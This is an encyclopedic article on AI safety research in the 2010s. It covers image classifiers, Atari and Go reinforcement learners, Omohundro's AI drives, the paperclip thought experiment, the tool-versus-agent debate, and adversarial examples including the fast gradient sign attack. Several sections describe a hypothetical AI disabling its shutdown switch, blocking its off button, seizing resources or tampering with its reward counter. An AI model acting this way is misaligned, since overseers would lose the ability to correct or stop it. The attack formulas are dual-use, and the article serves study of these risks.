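# AI safety research in the 2010s, before large language models

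## What AI could do in the 2010s and what "safety" meant

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. One part of it, powerful-AI safety, concerns systems at least as capable as people. In the 2010s no such system existed and nobody knew how to build one. The most impressive AI programs of the decade labelled photographs and played games, so the few people who worked on powerful-AI safety had to reason about machines very different from the ones they could run. Their work began outside mainstream AI research and attracted its first research grants in the middle of the decade. By the time large language models, which are programs that produce text, arrived at the end of the decade, researchers at several leading laboratories were working on powerful-AI safety.

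### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda", to a picture. Until about 2012, the best ones measured edges, textures and colours in ways that people had designed by hand, then used a fairly simple statistical method to choose a label. Deep learning instead trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and the networks learn what to measure during training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, the network that led the field to adopt deep learning.

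AlexNet is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with 60 million adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Five layers slide small filters across the grid and pass on how strongly each filter responds at each place. Three more layers combine the responses into 1,000 numbers, one for each category the network can recognize. A final formula, the softmax, converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

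Before training, these probabilities are worthless. The training set holds 1.2 million photographs that people have already labelled. The computer runs 128 of them at a time through the network and checks the probability given to each correct label. The aim is to make the average logarithm of that probability as high as possible, which means making its negative, the penalty, as low as possible. If a picture shows a strawberry and the network gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The program uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to lower the penalty, changes all of them slightly, and moves on to the next 128 pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran this loop for five to six days on two graphics cards. With so many weights, the network could easily have memorised its examples, so they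 also trained it on random crops and mirror images, and switched off half the units in two of its layers at random during training.

No one ever writes down what a strawberry looks like. This makes the method very convenient, but it also means the designers cannot tell from their own program how it will treat an unusual picture. Researchers began to exploit this in 2013. AlexNet also has no output for "none of these", so given an X-ray or a page of handwriting, it spreads its probabilities over the same 1,000 labels.

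### Why vision became the measure of progress

ImageNet is a database of some 14 million photographs, sorted by hand into almost 22,000 categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest using 1,000 categories from it. An earlier contest had used 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules, under which every team received the same labelled training images and then ran its program on test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, a program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched the label. The "top-5 error" is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

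The large database needed a shared test to have this effect, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out. The test let researchers compare rival designs directly, on a larger scale than ever before. Anyone could then follow progress in AI from year to year with a single number. Russakovsky and colleagues list the winners up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the error for the whole run of the contest.

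| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The jump came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the winning error by more than nine points, after a drop of less than three points between 2010 and 2011. The next-best team's error was 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. (Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but the official table from ImageNet (2012) shows that this lower figure belongs to a version trained with extra data.) Nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and by 2014 nearly every entry was one. It also quotes three pioneers of the method, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio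 and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that most of the field had "largely forsaken" such networks until the 2012 contest.

A trained person makes errors on about 5% of images in the same task, so from 2015 headlines could call machine vision "superhuman". But the task was only to match photographs to a fixed list of 1,000 names, some of them closely related dog breeds, and a program can beat a person at that without being able to describe what is happening in the picture. By 2017 the error rate left little room for improvement, and ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced the last contest.

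### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error instead of from labelled examples, which are of little use when nobody can say which action is right at each moment. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London company DeepMind, combined this older idea with deep learning and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s.

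The network received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The reward was the change in the game's score, and nobody programmed in the rules. For each possible joystick action, the network output one number, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each later reward is multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay.

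No teacher knows the true value of Q, so the program has to build its own target. After an action it observes the reward r and the new situation s′, and computes

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where "max" picks out the best action a′ available in the new situation. The target contains one more step of real experience than the old estimate did, and the program adjusts the weights to bring the old estimate closer to it. To take invented numbers: the network values a move at 0.5, the move earns nothing at once, but it leads to a screen whose best action the network values at 1.0. With γ at 0.9 the target is 0.9, and the estimate for the move goes up. Over millions of frames, the value of a reward seeps back in this way from the moment it arrives to the earlier moves that led to it.

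The program also had to try different actions to discover which ones worked. At first it chose every action at random, and over the first million frames it reduced the share of random actions to one in ten. It stored past steps in memory and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data.

The 2013 network beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reported results for a new version on 49 games. It outdid earlier methods on 43 of them and, on more than half, scored above 75% of a professional player's level. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. It developed this tactic by pursuing points, without a programmer specifying it.

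Scores differ enormously between video games, so in the 2013 set-up Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 during training. They noted that this left the network unable to tell a large reward from a small one. The detail bears on later disputes about reward because the system maximised a convenient substitute for the score its designers cared about, even though that score was shown on the screen.

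Go was harder. A backgammon program of the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, had reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, but attempts to repeat this in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. DeepMind's AlphaGo disposed of that idea in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict experts' moves from records of human games. It then improved by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the only reward. A second network learned to estimate from a position which side would win, and during play a search procedure used both networks to decide which lines were worth following. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, entered the match twice in their lists, once among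 the breakthroughs of AI and once, for the lost game, among its failures. (The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.)

### What these systems lacked

AlexNet represented "strawberry" only as a position in a list, and nothing in the network connected it with eating or summer. The Atari program used the same training method for every game but had to learn each one from scratch, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. AlphaGo could not explain its moves or play draughts. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) describe this narrowness as the general rule for AI systems of the period and language models as the later exception.

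Some programs could work with language. IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But engineers had built these programs for particular jobs, and outside those jobs they made mistakes that no child would make. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker report that when a user told a voice assistant "call me an ambulance" in 2011, it addressed the user as Ambulance from then on.

These limits determined what could go wrong. A classifier could mislabel a pedestrian, with fatal results, but it could not make plans. A program that played Atari games could not interfere with the person switching it off, because it could only make joystick moves. Anyone who worried in 2012 about a machine resisting its operators had in mind abilities that no existing system had, even in rudimentary form.

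### Two meanings of "safety"

To an engineer, a safe system works reliably and does not hurt people when something fails. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have pursued this for decades. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) find the same tradition in research on robots and other autonomous machines that work around people, in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. That research draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within set bounds, and on the aerospace practice of proving what can be proved and adding backup hardware for the rest.

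Dean and colleagues reserve the name "AI Safety" for a young research community that formed around the fear that AI systems could become capable of endangering people and society. Its members ask how to keep control of a system that can outthink its operators.

That question is much older than the community. Alan Turing speculated in the early 1950s that machines might one day take control, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

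How far the engineers' methods apply to Good's machine is disputed. Safety engineering learns from accidents. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that this approach is inadequate for a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, because a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. Computer security tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but safety of this kind would have to reduce it to zero, which they also consider impossible. Developers also could not release an almost finished version to volunteers and wait for bug reports. The argument depends on the premise that the first serious failure could be irrecoverable. If powerful systems arrive gradually and fail in small ways first, engineers can learn from those failures, much as they did with aeroplanes.

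Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims in the 2016 paper to have coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", with "AI Safety" as its short form, in 2010. He says he presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. Until then most people had spoken of "machine ethics" or "friendly AI". He allows that others may have used the phrase informally, and a footnote cites a 1995 article in a journal of engineering applications with "Safe AI" in its title. He can fairly claim to have attached the phrase to a research programme, though a tiny one. The 2016 paper gives rough figures of 100 people fully engaged in the problem and 10,000 working to make machines more intelligent.

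In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating AI safety with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argue that this shuts out researchers who do safety work for other reasons, gives the public a false picture of the field, and may turn people who doubt the catastrophe against safety measures in general. To show the field's breadth, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening. They sorted these by the type of risk addressed, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, on "undesirable behaviour", included the mathematical work on corrigibility (whether a system will accept correction or shutdown) and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

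The review shows that much safety research can be justified without appealing to superintelligence, but it is a poor guide to the relative size of the two concerns. Its search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data, although the reviewers required each paper to state a need for safe AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and included only some preprints. In the early 2010s, much of the writing on how to control a future superintelligence appeared in such places or in reports that small institutes published themselves.

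## 2010 to 2013: a few researchers outside mainstream AI

The two institutes that mattered most were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose, according to tax filings quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was self-taught and never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. By "Friendly" he meant an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. He later proposed that such an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. describe this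 proposal as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, and note that Yudkowsky did not specify how much agreement would be enough.

The institute gradually turned from building advanced AI to studying its dangers. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though Burden et al. date the new name to 2012. Its best-known donors were the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who helped program Skype, but it was still a very small charity. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gives its 2009 budget as $541,080 and notes that it lost $118,803 to a theft that year, equal to more than a fifth of the budget. Luke Muehlhauser joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became executive director, with no management experience. Two years later, by Yudkowsky's account, three people ran the administration and organised the research workshops.

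The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study existential threats and other big questions about humanity's future. Much of the discussion between researchers and amateurs took place on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on an economist's blog. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and in an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

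### The chess robot

These researchers shared an argument that Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. He also presented it in a ten-minute talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument starts with a robot whose only goal is a harmless one, winning at chess. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether its designers used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

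Omohundro argues that once such a robot is capable enough, it will try to improve its own software, because a better algorithm raises its performance in every later game. It would treat any barrier to this as a problem to solve. If its designers had made it averse to editing its own code, it could build a second program to do the work. But a careless edit could change the goal itself, and everything the robot did afterwards would serve the wrong goal. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings, state its goal explicitly and protect that statement from tampering.

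Most real systems have several goals to weigh against each other. Economists represent the weights with a utility function, u, which gives every possible outcome a number. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

that is, the utility of each outcome o times the probability that a leads to it, added up over all outcomes. A famous theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, connects this formula with rational behaviour. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it likes better. Three moves take it from Memphis back to Memphis, three dollars poorer. According to the theorem, an agent that is never open to exploitation of this kind must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Rivals in a market or in nature remove only the weaknesses they can exploit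 at present. A machine that can rewrite itself, Omohundro argues, would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them in advance, where this did not cost too much.

Resistance to shutdown then follows from a simple calculation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that utility is the number of games won, and that the robot will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its operator switches it off, which has a 50% chance of happening. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. If disabling the switch takes time in which the robot could have won ten games, that option has an expected utility of 990, so the robot disables the switch even though nobody programmed it to fear death. Computers, energy and raw materials would also help it win more games, and the formula doesn't count the harm of taking them from their owners.

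This calculation holds only if the robot knows about the switch and can reach it, and if its utility function includes wins far into the future. The robot's behaviour also depends on what the designers told it to maximise. If they chose the number in the register where it records its wins, it could raise that number without ever playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world, which assumes that somebody can write such a definition.

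Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, qualified Omohundro's argument by pointing out that an AI that might lose a fight with humanity has to compare fighting with what it could gain by cooperating. Suppose, for illustration, that it values victory at 100, cooperation at 60 and defeat at 0. It then does better to fight only if its chance of winning exceeds 60%. A weaker system is less likely to win and so has less reason to try, which makes the drives most alarming in a system that is sure of victory.

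### Paperclips

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he published in 2012, holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. A very intelligent machine could therefore have winning chess games as its ultimate goal and never reject that goal as silly. Bostrom defined intelligence as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is hard to dispute under that definition, since skill at finding means does not determine which ends to pursue. But it is only a claim about what is possible, not about how likely a given way of building AI is to produce a machine with absurd goals.

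Bostrom also generalized Omohundro's observation into what he called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. His example of both ideas dates from 2003. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, and everyone on it, into a paperclip factory. Greater intelligence would improve this plan without changing the goal. The system also foresees that its overseers would try to stop it, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent them from interfering.

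Burden et al. explain that asking for a million paperclips and then a shutdown would also fail, because any count could be wrong and the system can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Suppose each count has an independent 1% chance of missing a shortfall. The chance that every count has missed it is 1% after one count and 0.01% after two, and it never reaches zero. If counting carries no penalty, another count always adds a little expected utility, so a maximiser would go on to build a planet-sized counting machine. A designer who foresaw this could penalise the system for every count. Burden et al. allow that repeated patches might make the paperclip task safe, but they worry more about tasks that people care about. For example, a system told to end hunger could follow its instructions literally by killing people when they become hungry.

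All of this assumes that a powerful AI would maximise a utility function. Burden et al. find some support for this assumption in ordinary practice, since reinforcement learners are trained to maximise expected reward and most other learning systems are trained to minimise an expected penalty. But humans are the most generally intelligent creatures known, and they do not obviously maximise anything. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require maximising a utility function, and whether superintelligence does is an open question.

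The argument requires a machine with goals that extend far into the world and the future, but the theorem does not show that a machine would have such goals. Karnofsky noted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, so describing a machine as acting "as if" it maximised utility explains little until somebody specifies what the utility depends on. A system whose utility depended only on the quality of the answer on today's screen could be perfectly consistent and still have little reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

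### The AAAI panel

Established AI researchers had already looked into concerns about AI's long-term future. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied the near term, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third the legal and ethical questions. The groups then met at Asilomar in California, on the model of a 1975 meeting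 there about the risks of recombinant DNA.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested an outreach effort to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

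In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood as favouring careful study without urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. If he is right, technical progress changed their minds more than any argument from Omohundro or Bostrom did.

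### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was a more sympathetic critic. On its blog he had called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. He had also debated it with Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared some of the Singularity Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. In May 2012 he explained in a long LessWrong post why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

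Karnofsky imagined that the institute had developed a formal argument that its AI's utility function was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% if someone then switched the machine on. He noted that cryptographers have had decades to practise proving that their systems are secure, and their proofs still turn out to contain errors or to rest on the wrong definition of "secure". With the AI, he argued, a small mistake would be fatal, and nobody could run an experiment first. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, which rested on his sense that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

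Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores many possible routes and displays the best one, which the user may follow or not. Karnofsky reduced the contrast to two short programs. Both work out which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that a tool would have no motive to deceive its user, because it is never instructed to maximise P in the world, and that nearly all existing software worked this way or could easily be made to. In his view, a very intelligent tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, and would make most earlier theory obsolete. He thought Omohundro had missed this possibility by including goals in his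 definition of AI.

Karnofsky also doubted that AI would jump from narrow programs to a machine better than people at everything. He argued that making ordinary software more intelligent often meant making it more helpful, so developers who succeeded in building advanced AI might make it Friendly in the process. He saw a greater than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

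Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out several weaknesses in the tool idea. One said that the most valuable plans from a very intelligent system would be harder to check than directions across town. They would be long and complicated, and people would follow them without understanding why, so they might hand over control without noticing. A systems administrator said that a useful program usually starts by answering questions, and once it proves reliable, its owner lets it act alone to save time. Another commenter imagined the year 2080, when any student could buy enough computing power to build an agent, and asked who would enforce an agreement to build only tools. In the deepest reply, a commenter denied that calling a system a "tool" makes the mathematics easier to get right.

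These replies show that tools can turn into agents and that a plan can be dangerous even if the planner never acts. Tools may still be safer than agents, and the commenter who objected to the word explicitly declined to claim otherwise. Karnofsky had asked why the institute treated agents as inevitable, without claiming that tools were harmless. He had a strong point, since Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had not yet answered him in clear argumentative writing.

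Muehlhauser also conceded most of the complaints about the organisation. Karnofsky had criticised it for having few publications, few impressive endorsements and an unearned belief in its own superior rationality. When Muehlhauser took over, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

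### Five people in a room, October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two of his friends from Stanford University, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to argue about what the institute, by then called MIRI, should do. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

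Yudkowsky argued that civilisation was not dealing with AI safety, so MIRI should gather people who could map the theoretical obstacles and find the money to pay them. He had little hope that handing a list of results to a careless AI project 30 years later would work, because the builders would have to design for safety from the start, as engineers do with autopilots. Muehlhauser, who had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research at the start of the year, added that academics responded better to technical work.

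Karnofsky thought AI safety was far too hard a problem for one small team. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, and he expected the best work to come later, from researchers who could experiment on advanced AI instead of reasoning about it in the abstract. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a system's development they could add safety measures. He most wanted research on how an AI could learn a utility function without being told it. Amodei was inclined to look for ways to let people inspect an AI's reasoning and give it feedback.

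Much of the day's discussion was about whether testing can establish that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky trusted statistics only under strict conditions. If a system had passed 1,000 trials and the next trial came from the same source, he would accept an estimate that its risk of failure was below one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule, a standard formula, gives 1 in 1,002.) But he thought that becoming superintelligent would change the conditions. He imagined an AI that makes people happy in 10,000 tests, always by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that an AI that could make people smile in so many situations would need a rich understanding of them, and they did not see why its goal would be so crude. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference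 between a smile and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

Yudkowsky had a good explanation of why an AI could keep the wrong values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon make bad predictions and can correct itself, because, as he put it, "reality bites back". An AI with the wrong values gets no such correction, since it can succeed at everything it tries. Amodei replied that many potentially dangerous systems might misunderstand the world first and fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this depends on how AI develops, and said he would be far more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters.

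In the same conversation, Steinhardt and Amodei considered a tool AI, a machine that only answers questions, fairly plausible. Yudkowsky estimated that one without any goals would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. He expected people to need an AI's help to design an advanced AI, and he did not see how a system without goals could design anything. Steinhardt pointed out that programs without goals, such as proof assistants, already helped programmers. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might start out as a "big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into something like a maximiser, which neither Steinhardt nor Amodei accepted. Late in the conversation, Steinhardt called classical decision theory "a bad framework for AI", and Yudkowsky asked him to produce an alternative.

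Amodei came to think that the real linchpin was transparency, that is, whether people would be able to see what an AI was planning. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, this would be the reason. He doubted it, because developers look for something that works and try to understand it afterwards. He recalled reaching for an example, for a chapter of Bostrom's on machine ethics, of a bank's neural network that rejects black applicants although its makers have hidden their race from it. Something very like that had since happened, he said. He was less alert to the technology itself. A year after AlexNet's victory, he remarked that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt had to tell him that they were "the hottest thing around". (Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older kind, and thought their workings easier to see into.)

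The most concrete exchange was about an off switch. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested one that maximises its utility subject to a fixed rule that it stops whenever a certain input reads 1. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would obey the rule but put its hand in front of the button so that the input never read 1. Steinhardt agreed, and thought the full problem had to wait until researchers could describe an AI that reasons sensibly about its own place in its environment. MIRI soon began publishing mathematics on this problem.

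Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt never agreed on who should do the work. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed schemes for Friendly AI did not try to break them, as computer security experts would. Karnofsky thought this would change once good academics took the subject seriously, since criticising one's own ideas was normal in any mature field. Amodei argued that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, because his evidence that others lacked the necessary skills came entirely from Friendly AI, a field whose importance was itself in dispute. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with everyone's approval, Yudkowsky believed the institute had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before outsiders could take it up, while Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough.

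Karnofsky moved closer to MIRI on the value of funding work on existential risks. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (January 2014), he called these risks "a great opportunity" for donors and said they received far too little funding. He still disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI and about how much anyone could foresee.

### Talking to other researchers

Steinhardt discussed academics again on 21 January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser blamed a gap in knowledge, saying that researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away and then admit they had never looked at the evidence. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication were bigger obstacles. One of the first things he saw on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with, and he found much of Yudkowsky's writing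 neither clear nor concise. He said it was better suited to winning converts than to persuading sceptical researchers.

Steinhardt recommended starting from claims that nobody disputed. Badly engineered software causes harm, and people rely more and more on autonomous systems, so somebody has to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors. A researcher could accept all of this without believing in self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt thought the problem was really important, though he didn't share all of MIRI's views. He also wanted MIRI to show people a well-defined problem to work on next, such as turning an intuitive wish into a formal specification or building better tools for interpreting what a system has learned.

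Muehlhauser had once drafted a case along these lines, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the approach because they thought it would lead researchers to do work of almost no value, but he considered it worthwhile. He still expected the safety of a self-improving AI to be a different kind of problem. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, and he did not expect this to be possible with a self-improving AI. Steinhardt accepted that work on the easier problems might be different in kind, but still thought it was the more promising way to reach the harder ones.

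David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he feared that AI could lead to human extinction. He wondered whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, or were looking forward to machines replacing people. He found that most of them had hardly thought about it. One evening over drinks, a fellow student asked what would happen once AI surpassed people. Krueger said he thought it would eat the Earth, and everyone at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

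## From 2013: image classifiers fail in unexpected ways

In October 2013 Yudkowsky argued that passing thousands of tests proves little about an AI once conditions change. Two months later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, a team from Google, Facebook and two universities, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that even a tiny change can make an image classifier fail. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and altered them so slightly that the two versions looked identical. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich".

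They called these pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. They wanted to understand how deep networks behave close to their training examples, and did not start the work out of worry about powerful AI. One of the researchers, Ian Goodfellow, was then at the University of Montreal, where Krueger was beginning his master's degree.

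### Changing the picture instead of the weights

Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Szegedy and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the picture. For a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r the label l. The exact answer is too hard to compute, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is the ordinary training penalty, calculated as though the wrong label were the right one, and the number c sets the balance between them. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on every network.

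Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. The team also worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

More surprisingly, the same altered pictures often fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half and enlarged the changes somewhat. A network trained on the second half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images altered by random noise of the same strength. An attacker can therefore develop adversarial examples on a network they trained themselves, without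 seeing the target's weights.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a small change in its input. The factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 800,000. This is an upper bound, and the actual magnification may be far smaller, but a low bound would have ruled out adversarial examples. The paper offers only a guess about why they exist, which is that they may be too rare to turn up in a test set but spread so widely that almost every image has one close to it.

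### How the panda became a gibbon

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation and a much faster attack. In the paper's best-known picture, GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's ImageNet contest, labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for people to see, it labels the same photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

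The attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method, adds to the picture

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the training penalty for a network with weights θ, given the picture x and its correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the penalty. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the penalty. This takes a single calculation instead of a long search. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use for each colour.

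To see why such a small step can matter, suppose that the score for "gibbon" is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds about 150,000 values. If each of them moves by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.

The softmax exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, so a rise of 10 multiplies the odds of "gibbon" by about 22,000. If the label started at a probability of 0.1%, it ends up at roughly 96%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.03. The adversarial shift is ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture even when the change to each pixel stays the same.

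Goodfellow and colleagues argued that GoogLeNet, though not a weighted sum, comes close to one, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. They had some good evidence. Simple linear classifiers are vulnerable to the same attack, which would be odd if the complexity of deep networks were the cause. And when a deep network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

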